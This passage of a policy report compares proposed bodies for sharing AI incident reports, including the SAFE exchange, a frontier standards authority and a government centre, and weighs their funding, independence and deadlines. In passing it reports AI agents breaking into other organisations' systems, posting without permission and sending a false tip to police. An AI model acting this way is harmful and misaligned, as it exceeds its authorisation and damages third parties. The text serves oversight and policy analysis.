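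An AI levy could leave one firm paying a larger share than it does now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law raised $6 million a year from developers in proportion to their spending on computing power, and that Firm A accounted for 40% of that spending. Firm A would pay $2.4 million but would still have less influence than a Forum member paying $500,000, because Firm A could not withdraw its money.

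With a levy, influence would move to whoever approved the budget. Firm A could lobby that agency or Congress to keep the levy small, and legislators would have to decide whether it applied to foreign developers and to companies that release their models for free. A levy would also be the hardest of these designs to introduce, because it would need a law, while the others need only the members' consent.

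### SAFE and the Open Secure AI Alliance

The most detailed new proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published for comment on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations, look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them.

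SAFE would cover incidents caused by a member's own model much more clearly than the Forum's agreement does. Under the draft, as Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes it, members must report an AI system that does any of the following:

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

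Members would also report certain near misses, and would preserve prompts, records of what the agent did, and the permissions and credentials it used. The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a developer would have to report an event even if its agent or staff had believed the target was simulated. That wording would cover the Anthropic tests in which someone had left an internet connection open.

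The draft sets these deadlines, according to Axios and, for the notice to customers, Cybersecurity Dive:

| What the member must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a first confidential report | 4 business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days, when appropriate |
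| Give an update on the repairs | 90 days |

These deadlines would not have changed much in July 2026 if they ran from the day a developer learned of an incident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in one day after connecting it to its own agents. Anthropic identified its three incidents by Friday 24 July and published its account four business days later, on 30 July. The deadlines could have mattered more for the German wiki, where OpenAI knew of the activity for weeks, but only if posting there counted as unauthorised access. The false tip to the Philadelphia police might not have qualified because, as far as is publicly known, the model did not break into anything.

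The 30-day report is a form of publication after a fixed delay, and it would make SAFE more open than the Forum. But the member would write it, and the duty to report is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, at least one of which a cautious lawyer could find in almost any serious incident.

SAFE also lacks the legal protection that helped NASA's aviation safety reporting system succeed. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the alliance had based the programme on that system. The Federal Aviation Administration funds the system but leaves NASA to run it, and it usually waives the penalty when a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days. A private alliance can keep reports confidential, but it cannot guarantee that a court won't demand them.

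Nvidia's Julien Soriano said that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That is encouraging, but the most relevant developers had not joined the group he was describing. SAFE also has a gap to fill. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine, in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that existing systems for disclosing software flaws do not suit agents, because when an agent misuses access there is often no patch to issue. He expected near misses to be the most valuable reports, since companies never publish them.

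### Who would control SAFE

The draft calls for SAFE to be neutral, with "no single vendor or industry segment" controlling its findings, according to the Linux Foundation's summary. Its governance would represent groups across the AI industry, and government agencies could join only as "non-controlling observers". Participants could include independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

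The reference to an industry segment matters because six AI developers could dominate a host together even if none dominated it alone. But neutrality is only a goal, and the Linux Foundation's announcement does not set out board seats, voting rules or funding limits to secure it. SAFE is also meant to promote learning "rather than focusing on blame or enforcement", so it would probably have few ways to pressure a member that ignored its advice.

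Nvidia currently has the most influence over the Open Secure AI Alliance, which it started, and it sells chips to much of the AI industry. In September the alliance moved from Nvidia to the Linux Foundation (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*). This should make it harder for Nvidia to control admissions or findings. The Linux Foundation is also a trade association that depends heavily on corporate members, but it has many more of them than the Forum.

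The alliance also has political aims that could affect what it publishes. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, linked its creation to debates in Washington about regulating AI and open models, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). He said Nvidia was trying to "get in front of this conversation". The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites new members to help shape guidance for policymakers. A host that campaigns for open models might be reluctant to publish evidence that an open model had caused unusually many incidents.

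The alliance had more than 120 members about a week after its launch on 27 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). They include BlackRock, Visa and Capital One, which use AI but do not build frontier models. Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have also joined, and Amazon has contributed software. But in October 2026 the alliance's website did not list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

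Without those four, SAFE would get no direct reports from the developers behind most of the break-ins disclosed that summer. When Tech.eu asked why OpenAI was not a member, Weatherford said that several big companies had not signed and that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of applicants. He did not say whether OpenAI was among the applicants. OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter that led to the alliance, so they do not appear to oppose its general aims.

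In 2021, Forum members Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta (then Facebook) were among the companies, including banks and chipmakers, that committed $10 million to the Open Source Security Foundation, another Linux Foundation project. This shows that they will share the cost and control of a security body with outsiders. It is weaker evidence that they would report their own failures to one, because the foundation mostly deals with flaws in widely used software that no single member owns.

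### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may prefer to build their own host. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Unnamed people gave The Information a tentative name for the body and said it was planned to launch by early 2027. By late September the body was still a plan, and nobody had publicly explained who would pay for it.

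Its leadership was also undecided. According to 李's summary of The Information's report, the working group had discussed several people as chief executive, chair or scientific adviser, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The group had not approached everyone it discussed.

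The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both know the technical problems well. But Christiano would probably have to recuse himself from any case about OpenAI, so even a body led by well-known outsiders would need a recusal rule.

The authority would set standards for testing, incident reports and auditors, and decide how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The working group had not agreed on whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members thought the government's centre lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models, while others were still undecided about how to divide the work.

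The founders first wanted federal oversight, but that stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules, according to 李. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The federal government could still back the authority later, which would make it more like FINRA.

Without that backing, the authority would copy FINRA's structure but lack its compulsory membership and federal supervisor. Three founders paying equal shares would each supply a third of the budget, probably twice a Forum member's share. Stan noted that Bill Gates had recently called self-regulation insufficient for AI. One sceptic who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to answer public concern without solving the problem.

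### A government-led centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director. The plan did not specify who would pay. When the Linux Foundation introduced SAFE a year later, it wrote that there was still "no broadly adopted community framework" for confidentially sharing AI failures, so the AI-ISAC had not yet filled that gap, even if it had started work by then.

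A government-funded centre would not need dues from any developer, so no firm could threaten its budget. It could also send free alerts to the small water and power companies that the Forum does not reach. But its funding would depend on Congress and the administration. The centre for state and local governments had to start charging fees after federal funding ended in 2025. Automated Indicator Sharing, a government service, lost most of its participants even though it was free.

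IT-ISAC argued in its 2025 post that the government should use existing centres for AI threats. The argument is persuasive for hospitals and banks, which already receive warnings through their own ISACs and would gain little from watching another channel. Those centres also already have members, staff and confidentiality rules. But IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, because a new centre could compete with it for members. The existing ISACs also deal mainly with outside attackers, so they would be a poor place to examine why a developer's own agent had broken into another company.

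A government fusion centre would be a more ambitious alternative. Staff from several agencies would work in one place and combine intelligence, companies' reports and the results of official model tests. They might notice that three developers had the same problem even if each had reported it to a different agency. They could also refer a case to a regulator without asking a member-funded board for permission.

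Developers would have good reason to be careful about what they told an AI fusion centre, because anything they shared might reach an investigator. Earlier fusion centres also have a discouraging record. After the attacks of September 2001, American states and cities set up dozens of them to combine information about terrorism. A Senate investigation found in 2012 that the reports they sent to the federal government were often late, of poor quality and of little use against terrorism. An AI fusion centre would need technical staff who could judge a developer's report, as well as access to many agencies' files.

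### How the hosts compare

The table shows how far each host had progressed by early October 2026 and what is known about whether it could pass the three tests.

| Host | Status | Include non-members | Publish unwelcome findings | Act against a dominant funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Operating | Not in its confidential channel, though it plans a pilot | No published power to name a member | No published procedure, and losing a member would cost it information |
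| SAFE | Drafted | Yes, including researchers and infrastructure operators | Partly, through members' own 30-day reports | Doubtful, because the proposal avoids enforcement |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Plan confirmed by OpenAI, details only reported | Undecided | Unknown, though it would set incident-reporting rules | Unknown, with no enforcement powers announced |
| AI-ISAC | Proposed by the government | Probably, across critical infrastructure | Unknown | Easier if the government paid, but it would still need developers' information |
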